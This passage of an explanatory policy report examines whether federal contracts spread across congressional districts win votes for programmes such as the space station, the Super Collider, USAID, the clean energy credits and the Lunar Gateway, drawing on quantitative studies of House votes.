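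Contracts may also have influenced undecided members of Congress indirectly, by giving presidents a reason to lobby them. Bush's adopted home was Houston, and aerospace supported the economies of western states that mattered to his party. In February 1993, a spokeswoman for Gore said the new administration wanted to "preserve the science and jobs" (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

Appeals from the foreign partners are the weakest explanation for the station's survival. In 1991 the White House asked Japanese and European officials to argue for the station, but it is unclear whether their appeals changed any votes. According to The Space Review, the United States made its decisions about the station effectively alone and informed the partners afterwards.

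### Did members follow their president?

Some Democrats may have started supporting the station by 1994 because a president of their own party wanted it, rather than because it brought contracts home. But the historians Roger Launius and Howard McCurdy argued in *Spaceflight and the Myth of Presidential Leadership* (1997), which they edited, that presidents control space policy far less than people assume. The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2024) discusses their argument at length.

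Party loyalty had clear limits in these votes. In June 1993 President Clinton, a Democrat, was asking for the station, yet Democrats voted 153 to 104 to end it, while Republicans voted 112 to 61 to keep it. By June 1994 the number of opponents had fallen by 39 among Democrats, about a quarter, and by 21 among Republicans, about a third. Loyalty to Clinton can't have caused the Republican fall.

In July 1998, the House voted 323 to 109 against ending the station (Government Executive, *Space station survives House vote*, 1998). Tim Roemer, the Indiana Democrat who proposed ending it year after year, now used Russia as an argument against it, because the Russian economy was collapsing and Russia's parts were late. He lost by a wider margin than before. Republicans had taken control of the House in the meantime, and the first piece of the station was a few months from launch, so ending it would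 have meant scrapping finished hardware. These changes explain the wider margin better than diplomacy with Russia does.

### Paying for a station without building one

NASA spent $10 billion on station designs between 1984 and 1993, including seven major redesigns, and put no part of the station in orbit. Weinzierl and Sarang report that Congress approved only two-thirds of the first funding request for the station and that shortfalls continued. They also cite two space historians who argued in 1999 that keeping spending at $2 billion a year had become more important than building the station at a reasonable total cost.

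Spinney had described the same pattern in weapons programmes, which Congress kept funding but stretched out over more years. A contractor can earn as much from a year of redesign as from a year of construction. Contractors therefore have good reason to defend the annual budget but less reason to insist that the station be finished. Foreign partners need the finished station because their own laboratories are useless without it.

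The physicist Freeman Dyson called the completed design "a welfare program for the American and Russian aerospace industries". That was unfair to the engineers, and perhaps to the science, but contractors did keep receiving money through a decade when the station's purpose was unclear.

### The fight over its retirement

NASA plans to stop using the station in 2030 and bring it down in early 2031. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would keep it operating until 30 September 2032. *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032* quotes the committee as wanting to avoid "ceding leadership to China" before private stations are ready. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act* adds that the handover would depend on a private station first being proven for a full year.

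The station has local supporters. Boeing, which has the contract to operate it, favours an extension, according to *Key Senate staffer is “begging” NASA to get on with commercial space*. The Bay Area Houston Economic Partnership, a business group from around the Johnson Space Center, praised the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, is a senator from Texas.

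But Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, is also from Texas, and his committee's bill only told NASA to study an extension. Hofacker reported in *Aerospace America* in May 2026 that negotiators were reconciling the two bills. Babin also worries about a gap after 2030, but he put more weight on giving private companies a stable plan. Either position could help Texas employers, since Axiom Space, one of the companies that want to replace the station, is based in Houston. Mike Haridopolos, who represents the area around Florida's main launch site, supports moving to private stations after 2030, as he explained in *Opening Statement of Chairman Mike Haridopolos*. Rockets will presumably launch from his district whether the station is public or private.

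The companies hoping to replace the International Space Station have already won one dispute with NASA. In March 2026 the agency proposed adding a government-owned "core module" to the station, to which companies could attach their own modules. *The commercial space station competition finally begins* (Foust, 2026) reports that the companies objected and NASA backed off in June. Dave Cavossa, who heads the industry's trade group, had argued that NASA couldn't afford to build a core module and maintain the existing station while claiming it had no money to be a customer on a private one (Cislunarspace.cn, 2026). In October NASA asked for proposals, due on 8 December, and said it would choose at least two companies by April 2027.

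These companies are now a domestic constituency that competes with the station for NASA's money, and their investors want to know when NASA will need somewhere else to send its astronauts. But not all of the companies want the station retired quickly. Axiom plans to test its first module by attaching it to the station, and a company that is running late might welcome two more years of station operations. So far the companies have won an argument about how NASA should replace the station, which is easier than persuading Congress to retire it on time.

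Foreign companies are also joining private station projects. Airbus, Mitsubishi and the Canadian robotics company MDA are partners in Starlab, one of the proposed stations. At present, a government that wants its firms to get work on the International Space Station has to join the program and contribute. If Starlab is chosen, Airbus could get station work through a private partnership, even if European governments pay nothing.

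## Do legislators vote for programmes that pay firms in their districts?

It is unclear from the station votes whether contracts won support in Alabama, Florida and Texas or whether NASA placed its contracts where it already had support. Several researchers have used statistics to separate such possibilities for other programmes and votes. They found that local money had almost no effect on votes about foreign aid and a sizeable effect on votes about roads.

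Suppose 400 legislators vote on a programme, and contracts influence none of them. Parties A and B have 200 members each, and the programme gets votes from 80% of party A's members and 20% of party B's. Most contractors are in cities, which party A represents, so 120 of its districts have a contract, compared with 60 of party B's.

| | Members | Votes for the programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
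| Districts with a contract | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Districts without one | 220 | 92 | 42% |

Members with contracts in their districts are 18 percentage points more likely to support the programme, although the contracts changed nobody's vote. The gap disappears if we compare members only with others in their own party. Researchers call this controlling for party, and a regression can control for many characteristics at once.

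### Contracts follow legislators too

Controlling for party can't isolate the effect of contracts on votes if legislators help win the contracts for their districts. In *Who Gets Protection from Protectionism?*, Cho, Lee and You cite evidence that federal contracts in a district fall substantially when its House seat suddenly becomes vacant. The district's firms and voters haven't changed, so the former member had probably been helping to win the work. If a programme's keenest supporters also work hardest to get its contracts, contracts and votes will be correlated even if the contracts have no effect on the votes.

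Local politics can also explain why legislators support programmes that pay firms in their districts. *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (Thorpe, 2016) describes how military investment since the Second World War built up regions that now vote mainly Republican. A legislator from such a region who votes to fund a missile could be protecting a factory, following the party or agreeing with voters who favour a strong military. After decades of military work in the area, these motives are hard to tell apart.

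Legislators sometimes agree to vote for a bill in exchange for a contract in their district. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans, 2004) examines how congressional leaders use local projects to build majorities for broader bills. Such a deal wins the legislator's vote, but perhaps only once. A legislator who traded a vote for a bridge has no obligation to support later bills, which is a problem for a project that needs money every year for thirty years.

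### Foreign aid contracts made little difference

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), now closed, hired American firms and other organisations to carry out much of its work abroad. In the 1990s it advertised its "direct economic benefits" to "almost every state in the Union" and published figures for each state. Fleck and Kilby, in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics* (2001), tested whether such spending won votes. They matched more than 3,000 contracts, held by over 1,000 contractors, to congressional districts. They then compared these with House votes on aid in the 104th Congress (1995 and 1996), when a new Republican majority wanted deep cuts.

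Fleck and Kilby found that contract spending had no substantial effect on votes for aid once they accounted for party, general ideology and the character of the district. A simple comparison had seemed to support USAID's strategy. Democrats were five times as likely as Republicans to vote for aid, and their districts received twice as much of the agency's spending. Republicans on the subcommittee for foreign aid were three times as likely to support it as other Republicans, and their districts received three times as much.

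They also checked for influence in the other direction, by testing whether USAID steered work to particular members' districts. Once they accounted for where qualified contractors were, the districts of USAID's supporters, undecided members and members of important committees did not get much more work than others. Much of the original pattern therefore seems to reflect where the contractors were, as in the example with 400 legislators.

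Republicans from the Washington area, whose districts received a lot of USAID money, were an exception and voted for aid much more often than typical Republicans. Contracts may win votes for aid when they are large enough, but many government employees also live around Washington, and they may favour foreign aid whether or not it pays them.

The votes come from a single Congress in which aid had become a partisan issue, which weakens the evidence. The control for ideology could also hide part of the effect, because researchers usually measure a member's ideology from the member's other votes, and local contracts could have influenced those too. This is a serious concern for defence spending, which supports whole towns, but a small one for foreign aid.

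### Votes about one local question

Most budget votes are poor tests of whether legislators vote for local spending, because a bill mixes spending with policy and a programme usually keeps last year's money if the bill fails. Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, found a vote with neither problem. In 1998 the House considered an amendment to remove 1,653 local transport projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a highway bill. The Senate's version contained no such projects and President Clinton opposed them, so the amendment would probably have ended them. The House rejected it by 337 to 79.

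Knight assumed that members support the projects when the value to their district exceeds its share of the tax, much as in the balance that Weingast and colleagues described. Fuel taxes paid for the projects, which allowed him to estimate each district's share. In simplified form, his model is

probability of support = Φ(a × log g − c × log t + other characteristics)

where g is project spending in the district, t is the tax cost per resident, and Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model fits the theory if both a and c are positive, and in Knight's main estimates they were. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of local spending made a member 16 percentage points more likely to support the projects. The same kind of rise in the tax cost made support 7 points less likely.

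Local spending still had an effect when Knight compared members only with others from the same state, and when he accounted for party. The effect of taxes was weaker in these checks and often not statistically significant. Spending in neighbouring districts made no detectable difference. This suggests that members considered only spending in their own districts, even though some of their constituents presumably used roads in neighbouring ones.

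Districts that wanted roads most may also have asked for the most money, which would exaggerate the effect. Controlling for commuting times, urban population and local industries hardly changed Knight's result, but these controls can't capture everything. The committee that wrote the bill gave its own members' districts nearly three times as much as other districts, and all of those members voted for the projects. The results were similar when Knight left the committee members out. His model predicted 87% of votes correctly, but guessing that everyone would support the projects would have been right 81% of the time.

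A bigger difficulty in applying the result to ITER is that a road stays in the district, while a magnet made there goes to France. Knight's measure combines the usefulness of the road (b in the formula b + s − C/n) with the money spent on building it (s), so it probably overstates the effect that a manufacturing contract alone would have on votes.

In 2023, the US House voted on a resolution to overturn the Biden administration's block on new tariffs on some imported solar panels. Most Republicans voted for the tariffs and most Democrats against. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, an analysis by the political scientist Nathan Mariano for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs. The presence of firms that develop solar projects, which stood to lose from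 more expensive panels, had no significant relationship with votes.

Even if a factory doubled a Democrat's chance of breaking with the party to support the tariffs, that chance remained small. Only 12 Democrats, about 6% of those voting, did so. If a Democrat without a factory had a 5% chance, one factory would raise it to a little over 10%. Eight Republicans broke with their party to oppose the tariffs. Had all twenty followed their parties, the resolution would still have passed, with 217 votes instead of 221. The defectors often cited local solar businesses, which supports Mariano's explanation, but an estimate based on so few defections is imprecise.

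### Space bills with and without money

In *NASA Funding in Congress*, Machay and Steinberg (2020) analysed five House votes on space. They measured NASA's spending per resident on private contractors in each state and used a logit model to estimate how the odds of a "yes" vote change with each characteristic.

| Bill | House vote | Coefficient on NASA spending | Effect of $10 more per resident |
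|---|---|---|---|
| NASA authorisation for 1992 | 361–36 | 0.012 (not significant) | 1 point |
| NASA authorisation for 2000 | 259–168 | 0.013 (significant) | 3 points |
| Commercial launch, 2004 | 269–120 | 0.000 | None |
| NASA authorisation, 2010 | 304–118 | 0.017 (significant) | 3 points |
| Commercial launch, 2015 | 284–133 | 0.002 (not significant) | None |

A coefficient of 0.013 means that each extra dollar of NASA spending per resident multiplies the odds of support by about 1.013. An extra $30 per resident, roughly what NASA spent in an average member's state, multiplies the odds by almost 1.5.

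The two commercial launch bills had little to do with NASA contracts. The 2004 bill mainly regulated private spaceflight, including passenger safety, and the most disputed part of the 2015 bill gave companies rights to resources they extract from asteroids. The bills therefore help test whether members from space states simply liked anything to do with space. If they did, NASA's spending should have predicted their votes on these bills too, and it didn't. The test is imperfect because members with a NASA centre in their state were somewhat more likely to support both bills, which Machay and Steinberg attribute to local pride.

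Their main weakness is that they measure spending by state rather than by district. A member from a farming district in northern California is assigned the same figure as one from Huntington Beach, where engineers worked on the station. The 425 votes on the bill for 2000 are therefore matched to only about fifty levels of spending, so the result may be less certain than it appears.

The models also explain some votes poorly. For 2010, Machay and Steinberg predicted 72.5% of votes correctly, but guessing that every member would vote yes would have been right 72.0% of the time. For 1992, their model predicted a yes from every member. In 2000, members from states where the space industry had a larger share of transport manufacturing jobs were less likely to support the bill, the opposite of what local job interests would predict. Machay and Steinberg suggest that some of these members may have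 wanted a more generous bill. That is possible, but with this kind of reasoning it is easy to find a local economic motive for a vote in either direction.

### Towns that depend on defence

Most quantitative studies have found that local defence money does not systematically influence votes, according to Rebecca Thorpe's book *The American Warfare State*. Defence contracts are so large that an effect ought to be easier to find there than anywhere else. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), used data on subcontracts in each congressional district. Spinney thought the Pentagon and its contractors were spreading these subcontracts to win votes, but Mayer concluded that common beliefs about politics and defence contracts were "oversimplified and mostly wrong".

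Thorpe argues that earlier studies missed a critical group of legislators because they treated a defence dollar as equally important everywhere. A $50 million contract is minor in Los Angeles, but it may support the largest employer in a rural district. When she accounted for how much each local economy relied on military work, she found strong support for defence spending among this group.

Her data also suggest why a long list of districts can be misleading. In Thorpe's *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics*, the median district had no main defence contracts and one subcontract, while the top tenth had at least 48 main contracts each. A map could count both kinds of district as places with defence work. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2026), in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, found weaker employment effects from subcontracts than from main contracts, so subcontracts may also do less for local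 jobs than their value suggests.

However, dependence on defence isn't random. Regions that depend on military work may also have more veterans and stronger views about national security. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), a study of key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, also points out that most earlier research counted only income from supplying the military. A constituency can also have an economic stake in the broader aims of security policy, for example if its exporters need safe shipping routes. The effect of ideology on votes changed greatly over the period studied, so a finding from one decade may not hold in another.

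Case histories can follow a project for longer than studies of votes do. One of the six technology programmes that Cohen and colleagues studied was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which was supposed to prepare for an industry of reactors that make more nuclear fuel than they use. In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine* (1991), an interview about the book, Michaud reported Cohen's view that the case for building the reactor had collapsed by 1975, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected and uranium was not scarce. The government kept trying to build it for another eight years, with subcontracts all over the country, while its rising cost took money from more useful research.

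The history fits the theory but can't show how much the subcontracts mattered. Many officials also believed in breeder reactors, and few people like to abandon a project after spending years on it.

### Do voters reward the money?

Legislators have less reason to fight for contracts that voters don't notice. Early studies found little sign that federal spending helped members of Congress win re-election. Levitt and Snyder (1995), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, suspected that the members most worried about losing worked hardest to secure federal money for their districts. Suppose a safe member secures $10 per resident and wins 65% of the vote, while a threatened member secures $100 and wins 52%. The threatened member might have won only 50% without the money, even though comparing the two members would suggest that spending loses votes.

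To get round this, Levitt and Snyder used federal spending elsewhere in the same state as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a district's spending but is unrelated to how worried its own member is about re-election. Governors and senators help bring money to the whole state, so spending in one district tends to rise with spending in the others. Using only that shared part to estimate the effect on votes, they found that an extra $100 per resident gained the incumbent as much as 2% of the popular vote. Transfer payments, such as pensions, had no apparent effect.

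The method assumes that money spent elsewhere in the state doesn't itself change votes in the district. That could be wrong if, for example, a new plant just over the boundary employs many of the district's residents.

Even if the estimate is right, most contracts from an international project are too small to matter. The $4 million contract in the 435-district example comes to $5.20 per resident, which would be worth about a tenth of a percentage point at most. ITER's entire American hardware budget for 2026 is about 50 cents per American. Inflation since 1995 makes both amounts even smaller relative to the $100.

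Robert Stein and Kenneth Bickers argued in *Congressional Elections and the Pork Barrel* (1994) that the people who notice new awards are mainly those who already follow politics closely or belong to groups with an interest in the money. Kasdin and Lin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, also argue that legislators can claim credit only for awards large enough for people to notice. This suggests that many small contracts bring legislators less political benefit than a few large ones.

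In Knight's model, by contrast, doubling a district's project money raised its estimated value to residents by only 6% to 10%, so the first million dollars mattered far more than the tenth. But he chose a formula in which each extra dollar always adds less benefit than the one before, so it could not have revealed a minimum size below which nobody notices the spending. A local road is also visible even when it is cheap, unlike an order for valves.

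Large amounts of federal spending may not sway voters much either. *The Diminishing Returns from Bringing Home the Bacon*, a conference paper from April 2026, found only marginal rewards for Democrats in the counties and congressional districts that received the most federal infrastructure money. It measured support for a party, whereas Levitt and Snyder looked at sitting members of Congress, so the results don't directly conflict. But voters have become more loyal to parties, so fewer of them may now change their vote because of a new factory.

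Legislators could still respond to contracts even if contracts win them few extra votes. Managers and unions know what they stand to lose, and a legislator may fear that an opponent would blame them for a closed plant.

### When local money matters more

The results may conflict partly because the studies examined different kinds of votes. Spending in a legislator's district might matter more when the vote concerns a single project, when the district has a lot at stake, or when party leaders have no firm position.

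| Vote | What was at stake | Party division | Effect of local money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid, 1995–96 | A whole agency's work | Strong | Little, except near Washington |
| Highway projects, 1998 | Local projects only | Moderate | 16 points for one standard deviation |
| NASA authorisation for 2000 | A whole agency's work | Strong | 3 points per $10 |
| NASA authorisation, 2010 | A whole agency's work | Weak | 3 points per $10 |
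| Solar tariffs, 2023 | One trade measure | Strong | More than doubled support per factory |

The best-supported influence on legislators' votes is the size of the local stake. Fleck and Kilby's exception was a group of districts with unusually large aid contracts, and Thorpe found her effect where the local economy relied on defence. Each comparison was made within a single study, which makes it more useful than comparing results across studies of different programmes, such as roads and satellites.

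Some evidence suggests that local economic interests matter more in votes on a single project than in votes on broad bills. The highway vote Knight studied and the solar vote both raised a narrow question, and both showed an effect. CSIS points out that a Republican could vote against the solar tariffs to protect local businesses without holding up the party's whole programme, whereas in 2025 Republicans repealed most clean energy credits in a budget bill despite the investment in their districts. But the NASA bills covered a whole agency, and local spending still predicted votes on two of them.

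The role of party leaders is less clear. In Machay and Steinberg's model, being a Democrat made a member 69 percentage points less likely to support the NASA bill for 2000, but 9 points more likely to support the one in 2010. If party pressure outweighed local interests, contracts should have mattered much more in 2010, when the party effect was smaller, yet their estimated effect was about the same. But Machay and Steinberg also report that a dozen Republicans who had backed the space station under President Bush opposed it under President Clinton, while thirteen Democrats switched from opposing it to backing it. For those members, at least, the president's party seems to have mattered more than local contracts.

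Studies of votes may also miss much of what legislators do for local firms. In 2017, the first Trump administration pressed agencies to buy American goods. Cho and colleagues examined 2,053 federal contractors from 2015 to 2019, comparing firms that had Chinese suppliers before 2017 with similar firms that had only American suppliers. Firms with Chinese suppliers lost contracts after Trump's election, but mostly where their representative had no seat on an important committee and no local roots. Members with influence over an agency's budget seem to have protected firms in their districts without a House vote, perhaps because officials expected them to object.

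This kind of influence helps the firm more reliably than it helps the programme, because a legislator who can get a local manufacturer another federal contract has less need to save the contract it is about to lose.

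## Why did widely spread spending fail to save some programmes?

Between 1993 and 2026 the United States abandoned or cut back four programmes that paid firms in many places: a particle accelerator, tax credits for clean energy, a foreign aid agency and a space station near the Moon. Since all four failed, they can't show how often contracts protect a programme. They are more useful for finding the point at which contracts stop influencing decisions. There are also successes. In January 2026 Congress voted by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate to reject cuts to science that the White House had proposed, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?*

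### The Super Collider had one big home

The Department of Energy was building the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, in a 54-mile circular tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. Texas won the site in 1988 after a bidding war with 25 other states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology*. In May 1990 the House authorised the project by 309 to 109, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 453*.

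That support had collapsed by 24 June 1993, when the House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the collider, one day after it had spared the space station by a single vote, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The Senate wanted to continue, so the House voted again on 19 October and rejected the collider by 282 to 143. President Clinton called the loss serious but signed the bill, Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reported. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and finished a fifth of the work.

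The collider's tunnel and laboratory were in Texas, though it is unclear what share of the contracts stayed there. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) noted that the space station supported far more jobs in far more places than the collider. A spokesman for the collider said the project was large enough to attract attention but didn't employ enough people around the country to make up for that.

AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) names every member who supported the collider in October, so one can sort them by state:

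| State | Members voting | For the collider | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 29 | 27 | 93% |
| Alabama | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Louisiana | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| California | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| New York | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Illinois | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All states except Texas | 396 | 116 | 29% |

Louisiana had a factory for the collider's magnets, which fits the theory. Alabama's unanimous vote may have more to do with Tom Bevill, an Alabama Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the energy budget. Illinois had hoped to build the collider next to Fermilab, a physics laboratory in the state, but lost to Texas.

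Something other than the choice of site must explain most of the later fall in support for the collider. Twenty-five states had supported it while they might still get it, but the House gave it 309 votes in 1990, more than a year after Texas had won. Some of that support was probably weak, since the vote was for an authorisation, which permits spending without providing the money.

Rising costs are the most obvious possible reason. The estimate grew from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion in 1990 and reached about $11 billion by 1993, when Congress was under heavy pressure to reduce the deficit. Under the 1990 bill, the energy secretary was to find foreign partners to cover between a fifth and a third of the cost. Few came forward, and opponents repeatedly pointed this out. The department also couldn't account accurately for the money it had spent.

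AIP also pointed to newly elected members, many of whom had campaigned on cutting spending. Of the 113 who voted, 81 (72%) opposed the collider, compared with about 64% of the other members. If the newcomers had voted like their colleagues, the collider would have gained only about eight votes.

The collider's supporters noticed the threat and organised, and almost every member from Texas responded. The collider still failed because too few other districts had much to lose. The comparison with the space station supports this explanation but isn't a clean test, because Clinton lobbied harder for the station and its foreign partners were already paying.

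### Republicans voted to cut credits that paid their own districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar plants, battery factories and other clean energy projects. No Republican voted for it, but Republican districts got most of the investment. Their share is often quoted as 85%. An Oxford policy brief, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), puts it at 78%, or $327 billion of the $421 billion in announced private investment. The brief leaves out money from separate laws on semiconductors and infrastructure, which earlier counts often included.

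Mihan and Fankhauser scored each House Republican on investment in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's record on environmental votes. They named 32 who might oppose a broad repeal, at a time when about three defections could defeat a bill. They also warned that party leaders might pressure even declared opponents into voting yes.

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chair of the tax committee asking him to preserve the credits. Fourteen of them repeated their support for the credits in May, days before the House voted on a bill that ended or phased out most of what the 2022 law had created. The bill passed by 215 to 214, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted for it. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote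 but had intended to support the bill.

The Senate then amended the bill, and the House passed the final version in July by 218 to 214. Only two Republicans voted against it, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick was on the Oxford list, and the other 31 people on it voted for the bill. Mihan and Fankhauser had found no clean energy investment in his district, but included him because he had the best environmental voting record of any House Republican. His stated objection in July was to changes in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

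The largest investments were also in districts where they were unlikely to create opposition. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most money, 23 held safe seats, and only two had signed an August 2024 letter defending the credits. One of the 25 was Jodey Arrington of Texas, who sponsored the 2025 bill even though companies had announced $6.4 billion of investment in his district. A Republican with a safe seat has little to fear from Democrats but can lose a primary to a more conservative challenger. In Dai's terms, workers at a new battery factory had little electoral leverage over such a member.

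Local projects may still have had a small effect. Thirty-eight House Republicans signed a letter calling for full repeal, and only ten of them had projects in their districts. One of the ten, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, said he objected to endless subsidies, though his district had six projects and commitments for 1,933 jobs. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs, signed the letter defending the credits. He then voted for the bill and praised it for carrying out the president's whole domestic agenda.

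#### What the letter-writers saved

The supporters did win some changes. The first House draft kept the credits for biofuels, which addressed some of the concerns in the March letter. The final law also gave wind and solar developers until July 2026 to start construction and still qualify, whereas the House version had given them only 60 days after the bill became law. Credits for batteries that store electricity and for nuclear power lasted longer.

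The House letter-writers deserve only part of the credit for this. Farm states have wanted biofuel subsidies for decades, and four Republican senators had raised their own concerns about the phase-outs. Between the first draft and the May vote, the House terms got worse for energy companies because party leaders needed the votes of members who wanted deeper cuts. Those members had defied their leaders over spending before, so a threat from them to vote no was believable. The letter-writers also had enough votes to defeat the bill, but nobody seems to have expected them to do it.

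Investment reached many districts, companies lobbied and legislators responded in writing, but those legislators would not defeat the rest of their party's programme to save the credits. The CSIS study found that solar factories had a clearer effect when the House voted on tariffs alone.

### USAID's contractors had no early vote to influence

USAID hired American contractors and bought roughly $2 billion of American farm goods a year. Fleck and Kilby had found that its contracts won it few votes in Congress in the 1990s, but in 2025 the administration did most of the damage to the agency before Congress voted.

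On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Officials told contractors to stop work and held back payments, even for finished work. On 10 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, or about 5,200 contracts. On 1 July the State Department took over what was left. Congress had established USAID as an independent agency by law and had not voted to close it.

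Contractors organised quickly, and two of the largest, Chemonics and DAI, joined a lawsuit. In March the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay for finished work. But the courts did much less to protect future work. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion that Congress had appropriated for foreign aid.

Congress eventually took part in July 2025, when it cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at the president's request, by 216 votes to 213 in the House and 51 to 48 in the Senate. But by then many contractors had laid off their staff, so members were no longer voting on whether to keep those jobs. Restoring them would have meant forcing an unwilling administration to rebuild an agency.

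In February, farm-state Republicans including Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas proposed moving Food for Peace, the part of USAID that mattered most to farmers, to the Department of Agriculture. The programme ships American crops abroad, so the move would have protected farmers' sales without saving USAID.

The administration used similar methods on domestic programmes, though with more restraint. From January 2025, executive orders told agencies to pause and review money from the infrastructure law and the Inflation Reduction Act. GAO found that selected agencies had approved about 9,500 awards worth $128 billion, cancelled about 800 worth $17.8 billion, and not yet decided on another $33.6 billion. The cancelled awards made up about a tenth of the money under review, whereas USAID lost most of its programmes. Domestic recipients may have had better protection in Congress, but the administration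 also disliked foreign aid more.

### The Lunar Gateway lost after Congress had saved it

The Lunar Gateway was a small space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, with hardware from ESA, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The wider Moon programme had more than 2,700 American suppliers in 47 states, according to NASA, though many of them worked on rockets and spacecraft rather than the station.

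In 2025, the White House proposed ending Gateway, but its supporters succeeded at first in keeping it funded. SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Wants to Keep Gateway, SLS and Orion* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz proposed full funding. Spaceflight Now's *Republican-backed reconciliation bill passes, includes funding for ISS, Artemis programs* reported that Congress then gave Gateway $2.6 billion, with at least $750 million for each year from 2026 to 2028. The same law cut the clean energy credits.

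The money didn't save the Gateway station. On 24 March 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would pause Gateway and build a base on the Moon's surface. In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, a station module the company had a $1.9 billion contract to build. The 2027 budget request dropped the Gateway programme. It redirected the $750 million that Congress had provided for that year towards a Moon base, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

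Cruz's committee didn't oppose this. Three weeks before Isaacman's announcement, it unanimously approved a bill that called for a Moon base and supported NASA's other changes to the programme, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). The Spokesman-Review reported that the bill mentioned Gateway only once, in a request for a status update from NASA.

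Gateway's poor progress made it harder to defend. A subcontractor found corrosion throughout HALO's main structure in 2025. NASA's inspector general projected in *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) that Northrop Grumman would have delivered the module in July 2031, six years late, and that the station could not have operated before 2032. That was too late to help NASA land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, ahead of China.

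American contractors could also expect other lunar work. Northrop Grumman plans to reuse parts of HALO's design in three demonstration missions on the Moon, according to *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026). In November NASA chose eight companies to compete for ten years of cargo deliveries to the surface, according to *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future* (Boucher, 2026). A senator who wanted lunar contracts for Texas or Alabama could therefore accept the loss of Gateway and still get them.

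#### The partners' hardware

Gateway's foreign suppliers had no such choice. Airbus formally learned of the pause during NASA's presentation, according to Payload's *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag*. Another supplier, Beyond Gravity, was waiting to see whether Congress would approve the pause. The European suppliers could lobby their own governments, but those governments had no vote in Congress.

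In June, ESA decided to keep working on I-Hab, its living quarters for Gateway, until the last major design review and then see whether it could reuse them. European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency's Gateway Contributions* adds that the agency would slow work on a refuelling module and might use its communications equipment in another lunar programme. In November, Canada was still considering what to do with its $1.68 billion stake, which includes a robotic arm. An opinion article, The Space Review's *After Gateway* (2026), estimated that the partners had invested up to $3–4 billion in hardware that now had no certain use.

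Gateway's partners contributed in kind, as ITER's members do, but this gave them little protection. Russia's magnet helped keep Russia in ITER because the other members still wanted to finish the reactor. Once NASA no longer wanted the Gateway station, it didn't need its partners' modules. ESA's contracts kept some European engineers working on Gateway hardware after the project had stopped, which shows that a domestic constituency can protect spending without protecting the joint project. Continuing that work may be sensible if ESA finds another use for I-Hab.

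### Comparing the explanations

| Programme | Who ended or cut it | How | Where support failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | House of Representatives | A vote on the project, 1993 | Few districts outside Texas had a large stake |
| Clean energy credits | Congress | Part of a large budget bill, 2025 | Members objected but voted for the bill |
| USAID | President, then Congress | Frozen payments, then a vote on money, 2025 | Members had no vote before the damage |
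| Lunar Gateway | NASA | Stop-work order, 2026 | Its defenders accepted a different project |

Combining many issues in one bill hurt the clean energy credits, since members couldn't save them without also voting against tax cuts. But the same bill rescued Gateway for eight months, because Cruz chaired the committee responsible for the space money and could write Gateway into the text. The defenders of the credits could only threaten to reject the whole package. A large bill therefore tends to help programmes whose supporters draft it, however many districts the contracts reach.

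Party discipline also explains the vote on the clean energy credits much better than the vote on the collider. About a third of the voting members of each party supported the collider in October 1993. Members were free to follow local interests, but most had no strong local interest in the project. Weaker party discipline would have helped the credits, but it could not have saved the collider, which was concentrated in Texas.

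The president's control over payments is the most worrying explanation for an international project because it can make legislators' support irrelevant. Most of the theory assumes that contractors persuade legislators, who then decide whether to keep a programme. With USAID and Gateway, officials stopped the work first, and Congress would have needed to force them to restart it. Appropriations still help, but they protect a project's budget better than its purpose. NASA had to find a use for Gateway's $750 million that Congress would accept.

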